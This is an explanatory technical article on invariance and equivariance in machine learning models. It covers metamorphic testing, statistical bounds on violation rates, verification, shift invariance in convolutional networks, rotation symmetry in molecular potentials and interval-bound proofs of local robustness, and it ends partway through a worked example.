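# Invariance properties of machine learning models and their guarantees

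## What an invariance claim says and what can support it

A machine learning model has an invariance property if its output stays the same when some irrelevant feature of its input changes. For example, a photo app should recognise a dog whether the dog is on the left or the right of the picture. *Invariance testing for machine learning models* (Liao, 2025) explains informally that a model should produce consistent results when its input changes slightly and the correct answer does not. Testing or proving invariance requires first specifying what may change, by how much, and for which inputs.

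### Definitions

A model is a function f that takes an input x (an image, a sentence, a row from a loan application) and returns an output f(x), such as a label, a number or a text. Training sets the numbers inside the function, its weights. A transformation T turns one input into another; in the photo app, T might shift the picture ten pixels to the right. The model is invariant under T when

f(T(x)) = f(x).

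Suppose the app also draws a box around the dog. When the dog moves ten pixels to the right, the box should move with it. This property is called equivariance and is written f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged.

Exact equality suits labels, but a model that returns a price or a probability will rarely return the same digits for two different inputs. The claim therefore needs a tolerance ε, and the distance between f(T(x)) and f(x) must be at most ε. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) includes a tolerance in its definition of robustness, which has four parts: the thing that should stay stable, the thing that changes, the range of changes, and the tolerance. A claim that a model is "robust" is incomplete unless it specifies all four. The right tolerance depends on the use.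 Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller one for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

A specification is a written statement of which inputs and transformations a property covers and how much the output may change. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents a small language for writing specifications. Each specification lists the conditions on the inputs, then the code that runs the model, then the conditions on the outputs. In one example, if a bank's credit model denies someone a loan and that person's income falls, the model should still deny the loan. Checking this takes two runs of the model, whereas one run is enough to check that a person with no income gets no loan. Checking an invariance claim always takes at least two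 runs, because the claim compares f(x) with f(T(x)).

Claims can also be local or global. A local claim covers the surroundings of one input, for example that a particular photograph keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most two brightness levels. A global claim covers the whole input space. A global claim makes sense for a quarter turn of a satellite image, but not for "any small change" to an image, at least with zero tolerance. A picture of a dog can be changed into a picture of a lorry in steps too small to see, and a model that kept its label at every step would have to give both pictures the same label. Researchers therefore usually prove invariance to small changes around chosen inputs. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes the method, which is to take all inputs within a fixed distance of a chosen input x, compute bounds on the outputs, and check that the label stays the same.

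### The quantifier

The strength of an invariance claim depends on which inputs it covers. The formula f(T(x)) = f(x) may hold "for the n inputs tried", "for most inputs drawn from distribution D" (a source of inputs and how often each kind occurs), or "for every input in set S". "Our model is invariant to rotation" could mean any of these, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing how the developers established it.

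The strict version appears in Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*. Sort all possible inputs into groups whose members differ in one respect only, such as rotation. The model is invariant if any two members of the same group get the same prediction. The paper then explains why measuring this is almost impossible. Nobody can list all the groups or collect all their members, "largely similar" is a matter of judgement, and there is no agreed function for turning inconsistencies into a level. What developers compute is a score on a sample. With m test images and n transformations,

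score = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ c(xᵢ, tⱼ),

where c is 1 if the model gives xᵢ and its transformed version tⱼ(xᵢ) the same label, and 0 otherwise. Because of the product, an image counts only if its label survives every transformation. An average in place of the product can paint a very different picture. If each image fails at exactly one of thirty rotations, the product gives a score of 0 and the average gives about 97%.

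Even when researchers agree on a score, models with similar scores can respond differently to the same transformation. Liao and colleagues took twelve image classifiers with almost the same robust accuracy (a version of the score that also requires the prediction to be correct) under rotations of up to 15 degrees. For each classifier, they plotted how much its internal signals and outputs differed between every pair of angles. The plots were visibly different, and the team labelled some classifiers as invariant and others as not.

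The violation rate, which is the share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution on which the invariance fails, does have a clear meaning. It depends on both the model and the distribution, so a rate quoted without its distribution is incomplete.

An invariance claim can be supported by a passed test, a statistical bound, a proof about a trained model, or an architecture that guarantees the invariance for any weights. These kinds of support differ in what one must assume to extend the claim beyond the inputs tested.

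### A passed test

A passed test supports an invariance claim for the inputs tried with very few assumptions, and the test is easy to run because it does not require the correct answers. The general technique, metamorphic testing, replaces a correct label with a known relation between outputs, and it predates its use on machine learning. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network it is hard to check that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so the tester swaps the ends and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, even if the tester does not know the correct distance. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, gives a simpler example, in which the identity sin(x)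 = sin(π − x) can expose a faulty sine routine without a table of sines.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ (one is a paraphrase of the other, say), the outputs must stand in relation Rₒ. Invariance is the case where Rₒ is equality, but Rₒ can also be another relation, as in the bank's credit model. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) breaks the testing procedure into four steps: choose source inputs, transform them into follow-up inputs, run the model on all of them, and check the relation. Its worked example is a sentiment classifier that should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. Once someone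 has written the relation, a machine can generate thousands of tests from it.

Metamorphic testing produces false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, language models since overtaken by newer ones, in 561,267 test executions. On average 18% of the tests failed, and Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports a failure rate of up to 80% for the worst single relation. The team then checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were genuine. False alarms can arise because an automatic paraphrase changes the meaning or because two different answers are both acceptable. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a condition that any correct system must satisfy, so that a violation indicates a fault. Few relations in natural language are that strict, so the 18% is best read as a rate of failed checks, and the rate of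 real faults is probably well below it.

Language models are harder to test because the same prompt can produce different responses. Zheng and colleagues point out that this can happen even at settings that always pick the most probable next word. Before attributing a difference between answers to a change in wording, a tester should measure how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. This variation was not a major concern in the experiments of Cho and colleagues.

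An invariance test with no failures can also mislead. A classifier that labels every review positive passes every such test, so an invariance result is of little use without an accuracy figure.

### A statistical bound

Generalizing from the tested inputs to other inputs requires an assumption about where inputs come from. Developers commonly keep a random part of their data out of training and use this held-out data for the final test. The error on the held-out data is a good estimate of the error on new data if all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, a condition abbreviated "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed).

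Suppose a team draws 10,000 inputs independently from D, transforms each one, and finds no violation in the 10,000 pairs. The violation rate p could still be above zero. For a given p, the chance of n clean pairs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For n = 10,000 the bound is 0.0003. Doctors have used the same rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who report series of operations with no complications.

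At a million queries a day, a violation rate of 0.0003 means about 300 violations daily. The test cannot rule these out, though it does not show that they happen. To bring the bound down to one violation a day, the team would need three million clean pairs. The gap is wider for language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. A thousand clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.003, which at a billion queries a day means three million failures daily. Because of this difference in scale, a test can miss failures that appear in deployment even if the distribution does not change.

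Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast risk over many more queries. They measure the probability that the model's answer to each query shows the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method requires an extra assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, and they warn that the forecasts can be sensitive to the particular evaluation set.

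The 3/n bound holds only if the n test pairs are independent, a condition that is easy to break. If 10,000 pairs come from rotating each of 100 photographs in 100 ways, only the photographs count as independent samples. The bound is then 3/100, and it applies to the share of photographs with a violation.

The other condition is that deployment inputs come from D. If their distribution differs from that of the test inputs, which is called a distribution shift, the bound no longer applies, and the violation rate may be higher or lower than before. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diabetic eye disease that did as well as certified ophthalmologists in development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting. Using a model can also cause a shift, for instance if patients who distrust algorithms start to avoid the hospital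 that uses it. Freiesleben and Grote write that testing the i.i.d. assumption takes vast data sets, so in practice it is justified mainly by knowledge of the field. The "95%" in the bound does not include the risk that the assumption is wrong.

### A proof about a trained model

A proof shows that the property holds for every input in a chosen set S, however rare, so it doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed. This is possible even when S is infinite. For example, suppose a toy model approves an application when 2a − b + 1 is above zero, and S contains every application with a from 0.9 to 1.1 and b from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest possible score is 1.8 − 0.6 + 1 = 2.2, so every application in S gets the same decision.

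Programs that attempt this for neural networks are called verifiers. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property to be true. Many sound verifiers work with ranges, as in the toy example, and the ranges grow looser from layer to layer. Such a verifier may fail to prove a true property, which makes it incomplete. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sorts the methods by whether they deliver an exact yes or no, a bound on one side, a pair of bounds that converge, or a probability. All of these are called verification, so a reader cannot tell from the word "verified" alone whether to expect a proof or an estimate. *When to Trust AI* also describes quantitative verification, which computes the proportion of inputs that satisfy the property. That proportion equals one minus the violation rate only if the inputs are weighted by how likely they are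 in deployment.

A proof assumes that S contains the changes that matter, that the verifier's arithmetic matches that of the computer running the model, and that nobody has retrained the model since the proof was made. The first assumption is often the weakest. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, observes that research on attacks against vision systems is often limited to mathematically bounded changes to the pixels, while the changes that occur in practice come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene. Properties that depend on meaning typically have no formula for a verifier to check.

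The other obstacle is network size. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) reports that one family of bounding methods can handle up to 10,000 hidden neurons (internal units), while state-of-the-art networks have millions. For these larger networks, it points to converging bounds and statistical guarantees. The certification work for language models that *BEAVER* (2025) lists is also statistical. It relies on sampling or on adding random noise to the input, so its guarantees again hold with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

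### A property of the architecture

Sometimes the invariance follows from how the model is put together, and the weights do not come into it. Take any function g that scores a square image, write R for a quarter turn, and define

f(x) = [g(x) + g(Rx) + g(R²x) + g(R³x)] / 4.

If the input is Rx instead of x, the average contains the same four terms in a different order, because four quarter turns return the image to its original position. So f(Rx) = f(x) for every image and for any weights inside g, and the developers can retrain g without redoing the argument.

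The argument requires an exact transformation. A quarter turn only moves pixels, but a turn of three degrees requires estimating values between pixels and loses the corners, so the terms no longer match. The code must also implement the formula correctly. Because computers round, adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits, which is another reason to allow a tolerance. No amount of training data can remove the invariance. Two quarter turns make a half turn, so this f will always give a handwritten 6 the same score as the 9 made by turning it upside down.

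### Invariants in programs and controllers

In program verification and control engineering, "invariant" has a second meaning: a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. For a program that only moves money between two accounts, "the total is 500" is an invariant if the total starts at 500. To prove an invariant by induction, one shows that the condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. It then holds for as long as the program runs, and there is no need to list the states.

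In control, the condition is usually that the state lies inside a safe set, such as a range of heights and speeds. According to *Science of Safe AI*, engineers in robotics, aerospace and autonomous driving have long framed safety as forward invariance, meaning that under nominal conditions a system that starts in the safe set stays in it. Forward invariance concerns how a system's state changes over time, whereas f(T(x)) = f(x) compares two separate inputs at a single moment. A proof that small changes to an image cannot flip a prediction concerns the equation, while a proof that a controller keeps an aircraft within safe limits concerns the states the system can reach.

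## Shifted photographs and rotated molecules

Shifting a photograph slightly should not change its label, and rotating a molecule should not change its energy. A developer can build either symmetry into a network's architecture or train the network on shifted or rotated copies of its examples, which is called data augmentation. An architecture can guarantee the symmetry for every input, but a network trained with augmentation may learn it only partially.

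Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional neural networks. Their architecture usually does not guarantee the same output when a photograph is shifted, although developers long assumed it did. The design goes back to Fukushima's "neocognitron" of the 1980s. Fukushima claimed that moving a pattern would not affect the final layer's response at all, as Azulay and Weiss (2018) recount in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* The claim holds for a network made only of convolutions, but most practical networks also contain a step that depends on position.

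### Convolution and downsampling

A convolution slides a small set of weights, the filter, along the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Suppose the image is a single row of pixels and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The row 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 gives 0, 5, −5, 0, 0. If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the row 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 gives 0, 0, 5, −5, 0, so the output shifts by the same amount. Convolution is therefore equivariant under shifts. ReLU, the step that usually follows, replaces every negative number with zero. It is also equivariant under shifts because it treats each position separately.

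Many classifiers end by averaging the values of the last layer over all positions. An average does not depend on order, so it turns equivariance into invariance. In the example, both rows average to 1 after ReLU. Azulay and Weiss prove in general that if shifting the image only shifts the output of the last layer, the sum over all positions stays the same. The proof applies to any pattern, including patterns absent from the training data.

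Practical networks also shrink the image between layers, a step called downsampling. A layer with a "stride" of two keeps only every second value. This saves memory and computation and lets later layers take in a larger part of the picture. The layer keeps the same positions whatever the image contains, so shifting the image by one pixel changes which values it keeps.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with max-pooling, a common kind of downsampling that keeps the largest value in each block. Max-pooling in pairs turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one place gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The two outputs average 0.5 and 1, so averaging at the end of the network does not restore the invariance.

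A shift of two places is safe here, because it moves the pooled output by exactly one place. Each further halving of the image doubles the smallest safe shift. After five halvings, as in the classifier VGG, only multiples of 32 pixels are safe. Azulay and Weiss do the same calculation for InceptionResNetV2, a deeper network that shrinks the image by a factor of 60 in each direction. They expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

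### Predictions changed by one pixel

The algebra shows that invariance can fail, but not how often a label changes. Azulay and Weiss measured this on six trained networks with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. In one procedure, they cut a random square out of each photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. People could not see the difference between the images in a pair.

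For the three networks from the PyTorch software library, the one-pixel shift changed the predicted label for 6 to 7% of the cropped photographs and 18 to 20% of those on a black background. The Keras library's version of ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, did worse, at 14% and 29%. Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of shift to every image rather than searching for shifts that would fool the networks, so these figures are ordinary violation rates. They also show how much a violation rate depends on the distribution of the inputs.

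Developers had trained all six networks on randomly cropped images, which included many shifted photographs. Azulay and Weiss explain the failure by noting that a network can reach zero training error even if it is invariant only for images like those in the training set, and ImageNet's images are less varied than they look. Nearly every picture of a Tibetan terrier, for instance, is a close-up with the dog's face in the centre. To test this explanation, they used a network's internal features to score how closely each photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The violation rate was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical, even though all these images came from the same cropping procedure that the developers had used in training.

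Experiments with wider augmentation gave a similar result. Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after randomly shrinking and moving the images, or enlarging and cropping them. The networks' invariance improved mainly for the range of sizes used in training. The researchers found no sign that the networks had learned a general rule about shifts.

### Repairs to downsampling

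The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding samples. Zhang splits max-pooling into two operations, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result, and puts a blur between them. If the row in the example is treated as a loop, the maxima at every position are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. A blur that gives each value a weight of one half and each neighbour a quarter changes the two outputs to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but both now average 0.75.

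Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two random shifts of one image. On ImageNet, the strongest blur raised ResNet50's consistency from 89.20% to 91.31%, which removes about a fifth of the disagreements. Accuracy also rose, from 76.16% to 77.04%, which is surprising because blurring discards information. Consistency rose more on CIFAR-10, where the widest blur raised it from 88.1% to 98.1% for a VGG network trained without shifted copies, and from 96.6% to 98.8% for one trained with them.

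When Azulay and Weiss applied their own tests to Zhang's ImageNet networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predictions for shrunken photographs on a black background. This happens because ReLU comes after the blur. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 from every value before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the two blurred outputs become 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0, 0, 0, 0, and their averages are no longer equal. Whether the averages differ depends on the network's learned weights, so blurring cannot guarantee invariance.

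Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, argue that stronger blurring does not solve this, because ReLU magnifies the small differences that remain even after an ideal blur. They prove that replacing ReLU with some other activation functions, such as squaring, would keep the totals equal after an ideal blur. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) proposes another way to downsample and proves that the pooling step follows shifts exactly. By Chaman and Dokmanić's argument, this proof does not extend to a network that applies ReLU afterwards.

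Their own method, adaptive polyphase sampling, changes which values the layer keeps. A layer that keeps every second value of a row can keep either the even positions or the odd ones, and a one-pixel shift swaps the two sets. Adaptive polyphase sampling computes both sets and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. In Zhang's example, the candidates are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, with sums of 2 and 4, so the layer keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. The same rule applies to images, which have four candidates instead of two.

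| Downsampling | Output before the shift | Output after the shift | Averages | Averages after subtracting 0.75 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| Max-pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.125 and 0 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

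The layer keeps the same values in both cases, up to a shift, and ReLU and the later convolutions preserve this match. The final average is therefore identical for any weights. Chaman and Dokmanić report 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy. The argument can fail if two candidates have exactly equal energy, because the layer may then choose differently before and after the shift. They consider this very unlikely for real images.

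A network can also avoid the problem by never downsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10 and found it perfectly invariant, with about the same accuracy (80%) as a similar network with downsampling. This takes too much computation to be practical for larger images. Zhang estimates that removing the strides would multiply the computation in successive parts of a network by 4, 16, 64 and 256.

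### Shifts made by a moving camera

The guarantee for adaptive polyphase sampling covers circular shifts by whole pixels, in which the pixels that leave the image on one side reappear on the other. Cameras don't produce such shifts, but researchers use them because no information is lost, so any change in the output must come from the network.

When a camera turns slightly to the left, a strip of new scenery enters on the left and a strip on the right disappears. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that such small differences at the border grow with each layer and spread across the whole image, until the invariance is lost even in a network that never downsamples. A wide enough margin of zeros around the image can prevent this, though it takes more memory and computation, but it cannot help when the scene has changed at the edge. When Chaman and Dokmanić tested their networks with ordinary borders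 and cropped shifts, the networks were still more consistent than those with blurring, but the exact guarantee no longer applied.

Camera movement can also shift an image by a fraction of a pixel. If Zhang's row shifts by half a pixel, and each new value is the average of two neighbours, the row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5. The proof for adaptive polyphase sampling assumes that a shift only moves the original values to new positions, so it does not cover this row, which contains the new value 0.5.

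Real movement also changes an object's size and the angle from which the camera sees it. Azulay and Weiss found that enlarging an embedded photograph by one pixel, from 100 to 101, could change a prediction about as easily as moving it. In one of their film examples, a barely visible change in an otter's posture made a network's score for the correct label collapse. Zhang tested ResNet50 on short clips made by gradually applying noise, blur, simulated weather, rotation and similar changes to single images. The label changed between consecutive frames 7.9% of the time. Blurring inside the network reduced this to 6.9%, though the theory of shifts doesn't predict the size of that improvement.

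Vision transformers, a newer design, usually first cut the image into a fixed grid of square patches, often 16 pixels wide. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, so the proof for convolutions does not apply. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small, realistic image transformations poorly.

### The energy of a rotated molecule

A molecule is easier to rotate than a photograph because it is described by a list of coordinates instead of a grid of pixels. Rotating it by any angle only requires multiplying each atom's coordinates by a rotation matrix R, without estimating values between pixels. A guarantee for molecules can therefore cover every angle.

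Chemists use models called interatomic potentials, which take the positions r₁, …, rₙ of the atoms and predict the energy E and the force on each atom. In the absence of an outside field, the energy depends only on how the atoms sit relative to one another, so

E(Rr₁, …, Rrₙ) = E(r₁, …, rₙ).

The forces must turn with the molecule. This follows from the equation above if the model computes each force as the negative slope of the energy, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ. Differentiating both sides gives

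Fᵢ(Rr₁, …, Rrₙ) = R Fᵢ(r₁, …, rₙ).

An invariant energy gives equivariant forces. If the model's energy depended on orientation, its forces would turn an isolated molecule towards the orientation with the lowest predicted energy. In a simulation, the molecule would start to spin without any external force.

The simplest way to build in the symmetry is to give the network only quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the distances between atoms. For water, these are the distances a and b from the oxygen to each hydrogen, and the distance c between the hydrogens. Any function g(a, b, c) is invariant when the whole molecule is rotated or moved, whatever the function's weights are. Swapping the two identical hydrogens should not change the output either, and the developer can ensure this by using g(a, b, c) + g(b, a, c). These equalities are exact apart from rounding errors, which are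 usually negligible here but can undermine other kinds of proof.

A network that predicts vectors directly needs an additional mechanism, because the vectors must rotate with the object. One solution is to express them along axes attached to the object. *Proximity-Preserving Neural Subdivision* (Ugail, 2026) does this for three-dimensional surfaces made of triangles. The method refines a surface by adding a point near each edge. A classical rule gives the point's initial position, and a network corrects it. The network receives only ratios of lengths and a measure of the angle between neighbouring triangles, neither of which changes under rotation. It expresses the correction along axes defined by the edge and the adjoining triangles, so when the surface rotates, the axes and the correction rotate with it. Ugail proves this for any finite network weights, and his numerical tests found errors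 only at the level of rounding.

The proof assumes that the axes are well defined. The axes are not well defined when two neighbouring triangles fold almost flat against each other, and the program then uses a direction fixed in space instead. That direction does not turn with the object, so the guarantee does not cover these cases. Molecular models that use local axes have a similar problem when the atoms that define the axes lie in a straight line.

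Ugail also compared the method with a network without these constraints, which fitted the target surfaces better after one round of refinement. When Ugail applied that network repeatedly to its own output, it produced visible artefacts, and on one test surface its fourth round departed from the classical rule by more than 10,000 times the limit built into the constrained method. That limit on the size of each correction is separate from the rotation symmetry, so the comparison does not show what the symmetry alone contributes. Molecular simulations also apply a model repeatedly to the results of its earlier predictions, so a small error in a single prediction is weak evidence that a long simulation will be accurate.

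### Symmetry learned from rotated examples

Building a symmetry into a network requires the developer to know the symmetry in advance, and the specialised layers can need more memory and computation. Augmentation works with an ordinary network and requires only rotated copies of the training examples. A rotated molecule has the same energy as the original, so the correct energy of each copy is already known.

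Whether the resulting invariance is as good as the built-in kind depends on the metric. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) propose three metrics in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*. Let f(x) be a network's raw class scores for an input x, and let g be a rotation.

- The predictive distribution error converts the scores for x and gx into probabilities and measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
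- The logit error is ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖², the squared distance between the raw scores, which are called logits. It is stricter, because adding the same number to every score changes the scores but not the probabilities.
- The saliency similarity compares maps of the pixels that most influenced each decision, after turning the second map back to the original orientation. It equals 1 if the network relied on the same parts of the object both times.

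Moskalev and colleagues then trained small networks on handwritten digits in four orientations, leaving out 9 to avoid confusion with 6. One network had the symmetry built in by weight-tying, or using the same weights for every orientation. Another had an ordinary architecture and learned from rotated copies. A third also learned from rotated copies, but with an added penalty on the logit error.

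| Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation with penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The accuracies of the first two networks differ by only 0.6 percentage points, and the augmented network's predicted probabilities changed fairly little under rotation. But its raw scores varied widely, and it relied on different parts of a digit in different orientations. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned a separate set of features for each orientation. Separate features are enough to classify rotated digits correctly, which is all that ordinary training requires.

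The difference mattered once the team changed the inputs, blending the digits step by step with images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set. The invariance learned by augmentation deteriorated quickly, even with a small proportion of clothing. A developer who had tested the augmented network only on digits could not have foreseen this from its accuracy. The network with built-in symmetry stayed invariant throughout, as its design guarantees, and the one trained with the penalty also kept a low error.

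Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a milder conclusion with convolutional networks. Their metric compares the output for each rotated input with the average output over all rotations. For a sample D and a finite set of rotations G, it is

(1 / |D||G|) Σₓ Σ_g m(f(gx), f̄(x)),

where f̄(x) is the average and m is a measure of distance. The function f can be the whole network or only its earlier part, so the same formula can measure invariance in the internal features or in the final probabilities. For the internal features, they divide the result by the typical distance between different images, so that a network cannot look invariant merely because all its features are close together.

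Kvinge and colleagues trained ten networks with built-in symmetry and ten with augmentation on rotated digits, and all exceeded 98% accuracy. They then measured the networks' invariance to 45-degree rotations on several other kinds of images. The augmented networks kept much of their invariance in their internal features, coming close to the networks with built-in symmetry, and both were far more invariant than untrained networks. The final probabilities were more invariant in the networks with built-in symmetry than in the augmented ones. The researchers describe the carry-over of learned invariance to new kinds of images as mild, and suggest that built-in symmetry may be the safer choice when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

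Their built-in symmetry was itself only approximate. It weakened as images passed through the layers, probably because rotating by 45 degrees requires estimating values between pixels. A molecular model that works from distances between atoms does not have this source of error.

The two studies used different architectures, metrics and kinds of unfamiliar data, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Both used small networks for these tests, and Moskalev and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to other architectures and types of data. The studies show that learned invariance can fail outside the training distribution, but not how fast it would fail in a large molecular model. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) found that the invariance inside convolutional networks hardly changed when training started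 from different random weights, but did change with the data set and the transformation. For these reasons, the symmetry error of a molecular model trained by augmentation should be measured again on each new family of molecules.

### Invariance and accuracy

A built-in symmetry holds on every input that the proof covers, including inputs unlike the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. For example, an untrained network with adaptive polyphase sampling gives a photograph the same label after every circular shift, but that label is no better than a guess.

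A measured invariance can be just as uninformative. When Kvinge and colleagues tested networks on unfamiliar images, the final probabilities of untrained networks were more invariant than those of either kind of trained network, probably because an untrained network's output barely changes with its input.

Trained networks that are more invariant are often more accurate. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested how 150 ImageNet models, including vision transformers, responded when images were rotated by quarter turns or stripped of colour. They scored invariance as zero if the predicted label changed, and otherwise as the square root of the product of the network's confidence in its two predictions. The correlation between accuracy and the rotation score was above 0.9, both on ordinary test images and on collections that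 included sketches and artistic renderings.

The result depends on the choice of score. When Deng and colleagues instead used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another distance between probability distributions, the strong correlation with accuracy disappeared on most of the test sets they compared. Their own score rises with a model's confidence, and part of its correlation with accuracy may exist because more accurate models also tend to be more confident. The score is still useful for choosing between models when no correct labels are available, one of the uses they propose.

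Forcing a network to be more invariant can also make it less accurate, even if invariance and accuracy are correlated across existing models. In the experiment by Moskalev and colleagues, the penalty reduced the logit error from 98.6 to 0.02 but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the network becoming less sensitive to input changes in general, including those that distinguish one digit from another. In their larger networks, sensitivity to every kind of change fell considerably. For a simple linear network, they prove that reducing the logit error cannot increase the network's maximum sensitivity to input changes.

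## Proofs that small changes to an image cannot flip a prediction

A developer can build invariance to shifts or rotations into the architecture, but no useful classifier can be invariant to every small pixel change on every image. Researchers instead take a trained network and a single image, and try to prove that no small change to that image changes the predicted label.

### Local robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an image x₀ if every image x′ within distance ε of x₀ receives the same class. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, express this through the network's scores. If N(x)ᵢ is the score for class i, and the network assigns x₀ to class A, the property is

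N(x′)_A − N(x′)ᵢ > 0 for every other class i and every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The margin is the smallest of these differences. The distance ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 2/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to two levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If each value can take five levels, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures around x₀, far too many to test.

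Another distance, the Euclidean distance ‖·‖₂, limits the total change across all pixels. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) also describes a limit on the number of altered pixels, and a "patch" setting in which an attacker may repaint one rectangle anywhere in the image.

Interest in such proofs grew out of attacks like those Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013, in which changes too small to notice made accurate image classifiers give wrong labels. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. An attacker who has the network's weights can find them by computing how each pixel affects the margin, changing every pixel slightly to reduce it, and repeating.

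In the following years, many researchers proposed defences that withstood the attacks they tried, but others broke a number of these defences with attacks designed for them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) cites work from 2018 and 2020 as evidence that defences without proofs are often unreliable. A failed attack shows only that one search found no small change that flips the prediction, so researchers turned to proofs that no such change exists.

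### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, extends the range calculation from the earlier toy model to every layer of a network. Consider a small network with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, each of which may change by up to 0.1. It has two hidden units, and its margin m is their sum minus 1.7:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), m = h₁ + h₂ − 1.7.

At the original input, the margin is 0.5 + 1.5 − 1.7 = 0.3. To find out whether it stays positive, the verifier works forward through the layers:

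1. The inputs lie in the ranges 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.4 to 0.6.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
3. ReLU changes nothing here, because both ranges are positive.
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 + 1.3 − 1.7 = −0.1.

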